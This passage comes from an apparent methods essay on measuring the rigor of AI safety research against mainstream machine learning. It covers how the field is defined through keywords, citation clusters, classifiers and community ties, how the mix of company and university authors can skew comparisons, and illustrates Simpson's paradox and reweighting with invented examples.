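| Funding or community | Work by people in the safety network | Safety research by everyone else |
| Expert judgment | Work the experts know and think important | Obscure or early work |

Authors' labels would settle many cases if authors had a suitable label to choose. But the leading research repositories have no single category for AI safety, as noted in *How we define AI safety* by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ICLR's subject area for safety is too broad to serve as a label.

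Experts can recognize safety work that isn't labeled as safety, but they have to know it exists. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) groups work by research agenda, and the same paper can appear under several agendas. Arb Research tries to include early, hard-to-describe projects but admits that the review mostly covers problems people can already write papers about.

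### What existing maps counted

*AI Safety for Everyone* began with a keyword search that required an AI term, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage of a system's life, such as design or deployment. This found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential papers added 117. The reviewers kept 383 papers that cited a clear need for safe AI as a motivation and had results that applied beyond one narrow use.

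The largest group, 110 papers, dealt with noise and outliers in data. Only 20 dealt with what the review calls undesirable behavior, such as an agent that resists correction or tampers with its own reward. The review concludes that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering in fields such as aviation, and covers much more than preventing human extinction.

That conclusion is reasonable as a description of the 383 papers, but a search for "robust" was bound to find a lot of robustness research. Requiring a safety motivation removed some irrelevant papers but didn't add papers on deception or loss of control that used none of the search words.

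Citation clusters depend less on wording. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a CSET map that groups papers by their citation links. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles, then read a random sample of abstracts from each and kept the eight clusters where at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

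| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning (inferring goals from people) | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% |

The eight clusters contain 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the AI research on the map. Multiplying each cluster's size by its relevant share gives about 12,700 relevant papers. The appendix has lower shares for two of the reward-learning clusters (56% and 59%, instead of 81% and 62%), which would reduce the total to about 12,400.

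One cluster, on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), contains 4,406 of the papers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the field's technical agenda, isn't in any of the eight clusters. It is in a separate cluster with books on superintelligence and the future. Toner and Acharya describe that cluster in an appendix because most of it isn't technical. Clusters also change when CSET updates the map, as it did before the study came out, and the original eight no longer exist in the same form.

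### Drawing the line by community

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 forum post, separates "EA safety" from relevant work done elsewhere. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and treats the risk of human extinction as a priority. The EA category includes independent researchers, specialized institutes, and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Perhaps a third of this work takes place at universities, but the post counts that share only as EA to avoid double-counting.

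The EA side was small. The post found 94 people who had written on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, of whom 37 worked on safety full time. It put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000, and estimated how much of their work was relevant with a formula:

relevant share = *C* × *O* × *L* + *S* × *L*

*C* is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and *O* is the part of it that also helps with the safety of current systems. *S* is the share aimed directly at the safety of current systems. *L* is the part of both kinds of short-term safety work that would also help control a far more advanced system.

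With invented values of 80% for *C*, 5% for *O*, 2% for *S* and 10% for *L*, the relevant share is 0.6%, or 540 people out of 90,000. The post assumes that such work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI, which leaves the equivalent of 108 people. That is close to the roughly 110 researchers in a 2019 review of mostly EA-related safety work. But halving *L* would halve the answer, and the post's value for *L* is only a guess. The post gives its particular estimates with low confidence.

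Some commenters thought the discount was too small. One argued that people trying to do something else will rarely help with alignment's core problems, because alignment needs focused attention. The same commenter guessed that EA researchers had done about 70% of the work by value. Another compared the argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because many academics study animals.

A comparison of rigor can leave open how useful each group's work is. But if it sorts papers by community, the same experiment counts as EA safety or academic research depending on who ran it, so the result mixes differences between fields with differences between the people and institutions in them.

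Defining AI safety by community would also now exclude most safety papers at the big conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 forum post, checked papers for affiliations with known safety organizations or acknowledgments of known funders. It found such a link in 5 of 9 safety papers from 2019 but only 150 of 954 from 2026. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, too few to explain the drop.

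### Classifiers and their errors

To train a classifier, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the staff 75% of the time. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the classifier's precision was 73.1% and its recall 79.8%. Judged by the staff's labels, then, about a quarter of the papers it tags as safety are not relevant, and it misses about a fifth of those that are. The staff had picked articles that were likely to concern safety, so precision is probably lower across all AI research, where safety papers are rarer.

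These errors can make the difference between fields look smaller than it is. Suppose 40% of true safety papers have a given marker of rigor, compared with 60% of other papers. If 27% of the papers tagged as safety belong elsewhere, the tagged group's rate will be about 45%, and the 20-point gap will shrink to about 15 points.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, combined keywords with a language model. Their keywords matched 68 of 75 known safety papers (91%). Recall on other papers is probably lower, because the test papers came from the same surveys as many of the keywords. The false positive rate was 41%. The safety list included "testing" and "validation", which machine learning researchers often use to describe ordinary experiments.

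The language model then removed irrelevant papers. In a check of 120 of its decisions, it agreed with one human annotator on 109 and with the other on 113. The annotators agreed with each other on 111, which Roytburg and Miller report as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Since 111 is exactly 92.5% of 120, that figure looks like raw agreement rather than kappa. The check covered only papers that had passed the keyword search, so it can't measure how many relevant papers the search missed.

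Two maps from 2026 used language models without a keyword search. *Whose Safety?* defines safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and puts most robustness and explainability research in a separate class. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* makes a similar division.

| Map | Papers classified | Safety papers | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
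| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 from 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed with ethics | 91% and 94% agreement with two people |
| *Whose Safety?* | 69,290 from 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 85% agreement with a second model on the final decision |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 55,794 from 2019–2026 | 2,328 | No error rate reported |

The totals are similar but are for different sets of papers. Roytburg and Miller include robustness and explainability, cover more language-processing venues, and leave out NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025, when safety research was growing fast.

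*Whose Safety?* first screened for possible safety papers, keeping 3,172, and then kept the 2,182 for which safety was more than a minor topic. The study's model and a second model agreed closely on whether a paper was about safety or ethics (kappa 0.89), but much less on whether the topic was central enough (kappa 0.46, or 0.79 by Gwet's AC1). The number of safety papers therefore depends on a judgment that the models often made differently. One of the paper's authors labeled 131 cases where the models had disagreed on some label, and sided with the study's model in 73% of them. Because this check covered only disagreements, it couldn't reveal mistakes that both models made.

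### Papers that belong to both fields

Researchers don't have to assign each of the 300 robustness papers from the first example to a single field.

| Treatment of the 300 papers | AI safety | Machine learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them in both fields | 62.5% | 60.0% | Safety leads by 2.5 points |
| Leave them out | 40.0% | 55.7% | Safety trails by 15.7 points |
| Give each field half of each paper | 58.0% | 58.2% | Safety trails by 0.2 points |

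Counting the shared papers in both fields affects the smaller field more. They make up three-quarters of the safety sample but less than a third of the machine learning sample, so they largely determine the safety score. The usual margin of error for the difference between two scores assumes that the samples share no papers, so it would be too wide here.

Excluding papers that belong to both fields gives a cleaner contrast, but the remaining papers may be unusual, because they are the safety work furthest from machine learning and the machine learning work furthest from safety. A difference in rigor between those two groups is weak evidence about the many researchers who work in between.

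Counting a paper partly toward each field avoids an all-or-nothing choice, but someone has to set the weights, and they can change which field leads. Safety leads by 3 points if each shared paper counts 70% toward safety, but trails by about 5 if each counts 30%.

Existing maps suggest ways to set those weights. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* scores how central safety is to each paper on a seven-point scale. Roytburg and Miller, who study the border between safety and AI ethics, divide the number of safety keywords in a paper by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper with one safety keyword therefore scores the same as a paper with ten if neither has any ethics keywords. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so the phrase "AI transparency" alone could make a paper count as mixed.

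Reporting the three groups separately is more informative. In the example, the marker appears in 40% of the safety-only papers, 70% of the shared papers and 55.7% of the machine learning papers outside safety. Readers can then see that the verdict depends almost entirely on the robustness papers.

### Definitions that contain the answer

Counting only conference papers or only forum writing as AI safety partly determines a study's result before anyone scores a paper. Every conference paper has passed peer review, so a study limited to them can't show that the field avoids it. Hardly any forum writing is formally reviewed before it appears, so a study limited to forums would miss the work that safety researchers do submit for review.

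Less obvious rules can have the same effect. ETO's annotators leaned against classifying papers as safety research if they relied on benchmark gains to show their value. When a paper's argument or subject was unclear, the annotators assumed it wasn't safety research. Both rules may help identify a paper's topic, but they also select papers by how their authors support and explain claims.

Suppose 100 papers are about safety and 40 of them have some marker of rigor. If 20 of the other 60 are dropped because they are too unclear to classify, the rate rises from 40% to 50%. The rate for machine learning would not rise in this way unless its unclear papers were dropped too.

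The keywords used to select papers can also overlap with the rubric used to score them. Roytburg and Miller's safety list includes "formal verification" and "mathematical guarantees". A rubric that gave credit for formal guarantees would favor a safety sample drawn with those words. Researchers can avoid this if they define the field by topic and keep every rubric feature out of the definition.

### A separate field or a topic within machine learning

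People who treat AI safety as a separate field can point out that it has its own terms, research agendas, forums and funders. They can also argue, as the forum commenter did, that its hardest problems need people who work on them directly. On this view, forum posts and company reports belong in the sample, and comparing AI safety with machine learning is like comparing psychology with economics.

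The argument for treating AI safety as a topic within machine learning is that the two share methods and people. *Whose Safety?* found that 94% of safety papers used automated metrics and fewer than 2% studied human participants. Most of the recent conference papers also came from researchers without a visible link to the safety community. If safety is a topic, it is more natural to compare it with other topics, such as computer vision, than with the machine learning average, which combines topics that may differ from one another as much as safety differs from the whole.

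Conference data fit this second view well, partly because machine learning conferences only accept work that looks like machine learning. *Whose Safety?* found only 28 papers, 1.3% of its safety total, on controlling untrusted systems, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined. These are among the field's best-known concerns, and much of the work on them may appear elsewhere. So safety research at conferences looks like a topic within machine learning, but the work on forums and company websites may not.

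Co-authorship could provide better evidence. Roytburg and Miller compared safety with ethics and found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Their network contains no other machine learning papers, so it can't show how separate safety researchers are from the rest of the discipline. Repeating the analysis with those papers included would show this.

### Fixing the definition in advance

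Before scoring papers, researchers should register a protocol that includes their definition of AI safety and whether each borderline topic counts. They should also define the machine learning group, including whether fairness and privacy research stays in it.

It also helps to record several facts about each paper instead of one label. Coders can note its topics, whether its authors present it as safety research, and whether it has a link to a safety organization. The coders should not have seen the rigor scores. The researchers can then calculate the result under narrow, broad and community definitions without rereading the papers.

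Researchers who use a classifier to select AI safety papers need to check the papers it rejects as well as those it accepts. Suppose a classifier labels 400 of 10,400 papers as safety papers and wrongly rejects 1% of the other 10,000. It has missed 100 safety papers, a fifth of the true total if all 400 are correct. A random check of 200 rejected papers would find only about two of them, so researchers need to check many more or concentrate on borderline cases.

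Researchers should publish every definition they registered, with the counts for each. If safety trails under all of them, the choice of boundary probably isn't the cause. If it trails by 20 points under a narrow definition and leads by 7 under a broad one, as in the first example, the researchers should report that narrowly defined alignment papers have the marker less often and robustness papers have it more often.

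## Separating the field from who did the work

A gap between two fields can come from who produced the papers. In the earlier example, AI safety papers reported confidence intervals less often only because a larger share of them came from companies. Non-profit institutes and independent researchers also produce AI research, along with companies and universities.

Companies seem to write a larger share of safety papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives these counts for January 2020 to March 2025.

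| | University papers | Company papers | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | 438 | 255 | 37% |
| All generative AI | 3,140 | 1,272 | 29% |

If the bottom row includes the safety papers, companies wrote about 27% of the other papers in that row. The institutions include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Stanford and MIT, so the shares may not hold for smaller companies and universities. The table also has no column for non-profits or independent researchers.

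The safety figure may already be out of date. *Whose Safety?* found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025 at the venues it covered. About 59% of its six-year total appeared in 2025, a year the other count barely includes.

### How a producer can change the score

A company can test a model before releasing it, which may give it better evidence than any outsider has. But outsiders can't repeat the test, so a paper reporting it loses points for openness and independent verification. Working for a company doesn't guarantee access, though. Some company researchers told the publication Transformer that they have little more access than academics do.

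A laboratory's budget could also raise or lower its score for confidence intervals. A rich laboratory can afford to repeat a small experiment many times and report how much the results vary, but it can also spend the money on one large training run that is too expensive to repeat. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing) and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer.

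A former OpenAI employee described an internal review process there that involved policy, communications and legal staff. Such reviewers may have no interest in the statistics, but if they cut a paragraph about the training data, the paper could lose a marker of rigor that its authors had earned.

Gundersen (2019), in *Standing on the Feet of Giants*, gives commercial reasons for both openness and secrecy. Companies that publish research and give away software build a reputation and attract recruits, who may already know the company's tools. Companies may also leave important details out of a paper so that competitors waste time working them out. A company that sells a model also benefits if its safeguards appear to work.

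Non-profits have this problem too. Many depend on donors who worry about catastrophic risks from AI and might find a reassuring result less interesting than an alarming one. Sorting research by who produced it also doesn't fully separate it by funding source, because Coefficient Giving's grants for work on advanced AI go to universities and individuals as well as non-profits.

Supervision varies as well. MATS, a program that pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, received about 20 times as many applications in 2025 as in 2022. Some researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. An experienced supervisor would probably catch that, whether at a university, a company or a non-profit.

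University researchers usually need publications for their careers. Gundersen points out that documenting an experiment takes time researchers could spend on the next paper, so cutting corners can be rational. But a conference paper has to pass peer review and often a checklist, while a company's blog post doesn't. The pressure to publish at conferences could therefore make university work more hurried and still lead it to meet more of a rubric's criteria.

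None of this is specific to AI safety. A company that builds image generators has lawyers and competitors too.

### Universities and companies compared

Older studies favored universities. In *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, Collberg and Proebsting (2016) searched for the code behind the results of 601 computer systems papers and tried to build it. They succeeded within 30 minutes for 32.3% of the papers they could assess, and for 48.3% with no time limit. They didn't check whether the code produced the published results.

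Papers with only university authors did better than average, and those with only company authors did badly. Joint papers were also below average, though Collberg and Proebsting weren't sure why. They suggested that the company might have restricted the code or that the work might have come from a student's summer internship. Universities could also be obstructive. Before the study, Collberg and Proebsting asked a university for its researchers' emails about some missing code, and it demanded $2,263.66 to find and release them.

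Gundersen compared papers by author affiliation, using the 325 empirical AI papers he had earlier surveyed with Kjensmo. University researchers had written 268 of them, companies 10, and mixed teams 47. He combined the company and mixed-team papers because ten papers were too few to analyze separately. University papers scored higher on 15 of 16 items, but the difference was statistically significant for only three: sharing the training data (61% of university papers against 40% of the others), describing the hardware (30% against 14%) and stating a hypothesis (6% against none). University papers also scored higher on his three overall measures, but not significantly.

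Microsoft and IBM accounted for 49% of the papers in the combined group, so the result partly reflects those two companies. Eight papers in the group involved private research institutes or government bodies instead of companies.

Coakley and colleagues used a language model to score a far larger sample of 52,328 empirical conference papers. For each of their seven markers, they compared university and company papers at each of five conferences in each year from 2014 to 2024. IJCAI didn't meet in 2014, which left 378 comparisons. Company papers had the marker more often in 200 comparisons and university papers in 177, with one tie. One-sided tests gave *p* = 0.13 for a company lead and *p* = 0.89 for a university lead, and they concluded that there was no evidence of a systematic difference.

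University papers did better in more of the comparisons from 2014 to 2017, and company papers did from 2018 onward. Coakley and colleagues note that the share of papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen. They suggest that the remaining company papers may be essentially academic research, or work whose code and data no longer give the company an advantage. If so, companies may have changed what they publish more than how carefully they document it.

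The test has several problems. It counts wins but ignores their size, and some of the gaps are tiny. These are the language model's figures for the three conferences in both the study and Gundersen's survey (AAAI 2014, AAAI 2016 and IJCAI 2016).

| Marker | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 46.9% | 44.7% |
| Open code | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| Open datasets | 67.9% | 63.3% |
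| Dataset splits | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Hardware | 26.1% | 23.0% |
| Software versions | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| Experiment settings | 76.9% | 75.7% |

Universities win six of the seven comparisons, but they lead by only one percentage point on open code. Counting wins gives that lead the same weight as a lead of 30 points. It also gives small conferences the same weight as large ones. ICLR had 38 papers in 2014 and NeurIPS had 4,035 in 2024, yet each contributes seven comparisons.

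The *p*-values are also valid only if the comparisons are independent, and these are not. The same papers supply all seven markers for a given conference and year, and many of the same laboratories return every year. Differences on a given marker also tend to go the same way. At all five conferences in 2024, company papers specified their dataset splits more often and university papers shared code more often. The first difference also appeared in nearly every earlier comparison, and the second in most.

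The total is nearly even partly because steady leads in opposite directions cancel out, so it doesn't show that universities and companies document their work equally well. The company lead since 2018 is also easy to misread, because universities are still ahead on open code, probably the most useful of the seven markers for reproducing a result. A better analysis would estimate the gap on each marker within each conference and year, and account for similarities among papers from the same laboratory.

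### Deciding what counts as a company paper

Coakley and colleagues count a paper as a company paper if at least one author works for a company. They chose this rule because only 11 of the 400 hand-scored papers had all their authors in industry, too few to test whether the language model could recognize such papers. But most of the papers that meet this rule also have university authors, and university researchers lead many of them.

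In language processing, the number of papers that count as industry work depends heavily on the rule used to classify them. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that 16,226 of 58,687 papers had at least one company author, but only 1,574 had company authors alone. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that about 80% of joint papers at leading AI conferences have a first author from a university. If that also holds for the language-processing papers, classifying them by first author would give a third, very different count.

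| A paper counts as a company paper if | Share of language-processing papers |
|---|---|
| At least one author works for a company | 28% |
| The first author works for a company | About 8% |
| All the authors work for companies | 3% |

The broadest rule, which counts joint papers as company papers, can hide a real difference between companies and universities. Suppose 30% of all-company papers share code, compared with 60% of joint papers and 70% of university papers. If about a tenth of the "company" group is all-company, as in language processing, the group's rate is 57%, and the 40-point gap between companies and universities looks like a 13-point gap. This could partly explain why Coakley and colleagues found little difference between the two.

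The narrowest rule avoids the mixing but leaves few papers to study. A first-author rule is a reasonable compromise, since the first author usually does most of the writing, but it doesn't reliably show who paid for the computing or who had to approve the text. Some people also work for a university and a company at the same time, as Gundersen notes of Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. An intern may list only a university on a paper that used a company's models.

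Affiliations are hard to code, even for experts. The two reviewers in Bean's study of benchmarks agreed on the authors' type of employer only 73% of the time. Coders should therefore record the facts about each paper before applying a rule to classify it. They can note every author's affiliations, the first and last authors' main employers, who supplied the computing, and whether the study used an unreleased model. Non-profits and government bodies should have their own categories. Researchers can then repeat the comparison under several rules without rereading the papers.

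### How the mix can reverse a result

In this invented example, safety papers share code more often than machine learning papers from the same kind of producer, but less often overall.

| | Mainstream machine learning | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Company papers that share code | 30% | 40% |
| University papers that share code | 70% | 80% |
| Share of papers from companies | 20% | 60% |
| All papers that share code | 62% | 56% |

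The machine learning total is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62%, and the safety total is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 80% = 56%. Safety is 10 points ahead among both company and university papers, yet 6 points behind overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because companies share code less often than universities in both fields, and they write 60% of the safety papers but only 20% of the machine learning papers.

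Researchers can remove the effect of the mix by calculating what each field's overall rate would be if both fields had the same share of company papers. With half from companies and half from universities, machine learning's rate is (30% + 70%) / 2 = 50% and safety's is (40% + 80%) / 2 = 60%. Safety would also lead by 10 points under any other mix applied to both fields, because it leads by 10 points among both company and university papers.

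The original gap has two parts:

overall gap = gap within each group − (difference in company share × universities' lead over companies)

The company shares differ by 40 percentage points and universities lead companies by 40 points, so the mix lowers safety's overall result by 0.40 × 40 = 16 points. This turns safety's 10-point lead into a 6-point deficit.

The same calculation shows roughly how much the real mix might matter. In the counts for 2020 to 2025, companies account for 37% of safety papers and about 27% of other work on generative AI. If universities led companies by 40 points on some marker, this difference would lower safety's score by about 4 points. That is enough to distort a close comparison but not to reverse a 10-point lead, which would take a difference of more than 25 points in company share. A sample with many company blog posts and system cards could easily differ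 by that much.

Reweighting gives a less clear answer when the gap between fields varies between groups. Suppose safety leads by 10 points among company papers but trails by 10 among university papers. If both fields are weighted to 20% company papers, safety trails by 6 points overall, but at 60% it leads by 2. Because the chosen mix determines which field comes out ahead, researchers should report the two groups separately.

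Reweighting also can't make up for a lack of papers from one group. If a sample of 100 has 95 university papers and five company papers, reweighting to an equal mix gives those five papers half the total weight. With the machine learning rates above, the margin of error on the field's score would grow from about 9 percentage points to about 21. Researchers who plan to adjust for who did the work should draw enough papers from each group at the start.

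### When to adjust

Adjusting for who did the work makes sense when the question is whether a field's norms make its research more or less rigorous. Comparing safety and machine learning papers from the same kind of producer comes closer to showing what would happen if the same people changed fields.

Adjustment is misleading when the question is how reliable the existing literature is. A policymaker who relies on safety research has to use the papers that exist, and in the example only 56% of them share code. Knowing that the figure would be 60% with fewer company papers doesn't let her check any more of them. Adjustment also doesn't help to decide whether a paper supports its own claims, because readers can't see the evidence a company withholds, even though the company may have good legal reasons for withholding it.

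Adjusting for who did the work can also remove part of the field's own effect. Transformer describes safety researchers who avoid universities because they want the best models or think there is too little time for slow academic work. If the field's priorities push people into companies that then stop them from releasing code, those priorities lower the field's score partly by raising the company share. Comparing fields with an equal mix of producers would hide that effect. But if the cost of computing moved the work into companies, the field's norms aren't responsible, and adjustment makes more sense. Probably both have happened, so a study should give the adjusted and unadjusted figures and explain what each one measures.

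Groups of researchers may also score differently because they study different topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that companies' safety work focuses more on alignment and on testing and evaluation than on governance and risks after deployment. If researchers can rarely share everything from tests of unreleased models, companies will score lower partly because they publish more of those tests.

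Researchers could compare producers within each topic, but they would need many papers. Dividing the minimum of 30 papers in Navaie's registered study among its four topics and three kinds of producer would leave an average of 2.5 papers per group.

### Producers found in only one field

Reweighting requires a score for each kind of producer in both fields. AI safety includes independent researchers who publish on forums, but a sample of machine learning conference papers may contain almost no work by independent researchers. If they wrote 30 of the 100 papers and posts in a safety sample, the machine learning sample may have too few papers by independent researchers to compare with those 30.

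| Producer | Safety papers | Safety papers that share code | Machine learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 40 | 16 (40%) | 30% |
| Universities | 30 | 24 (80%) | 70% |
| Independent researchers | 30 | 6 (20%) | Unknown |

Safety's overall code-sharing rate is 46%. To give machine learning the same mix of researchers, we would have to guess how often its independent researchers would share code. The adjusted machine learning rate would be 33% if none did and 63% if all did. Safety's rate falls between these, so the data can't show which field would have the higher rate.

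Grouping independent researchers with universities, under a label such as "non-company", makes the comparison worse. In the combined safety group, 30 of 60 papers (50%) share code, compared with 70% of machine learning's university papers. Safety therefore appears to trail by 20 points outside companies, although its university papers lead by 10 points.

The safer choice is to compare companies with companies and universities with universities, and to state that the result covers only 70% of the safety sample. Non-profits may have closer counterparts in mainstream AI research, such as the Allen Institute for AI, although Gundersen's survey grouped institutes of this kind with companies. Independent researchers should get their own row in the results, because their forum posts are part of what critics of AI safety have in mind.
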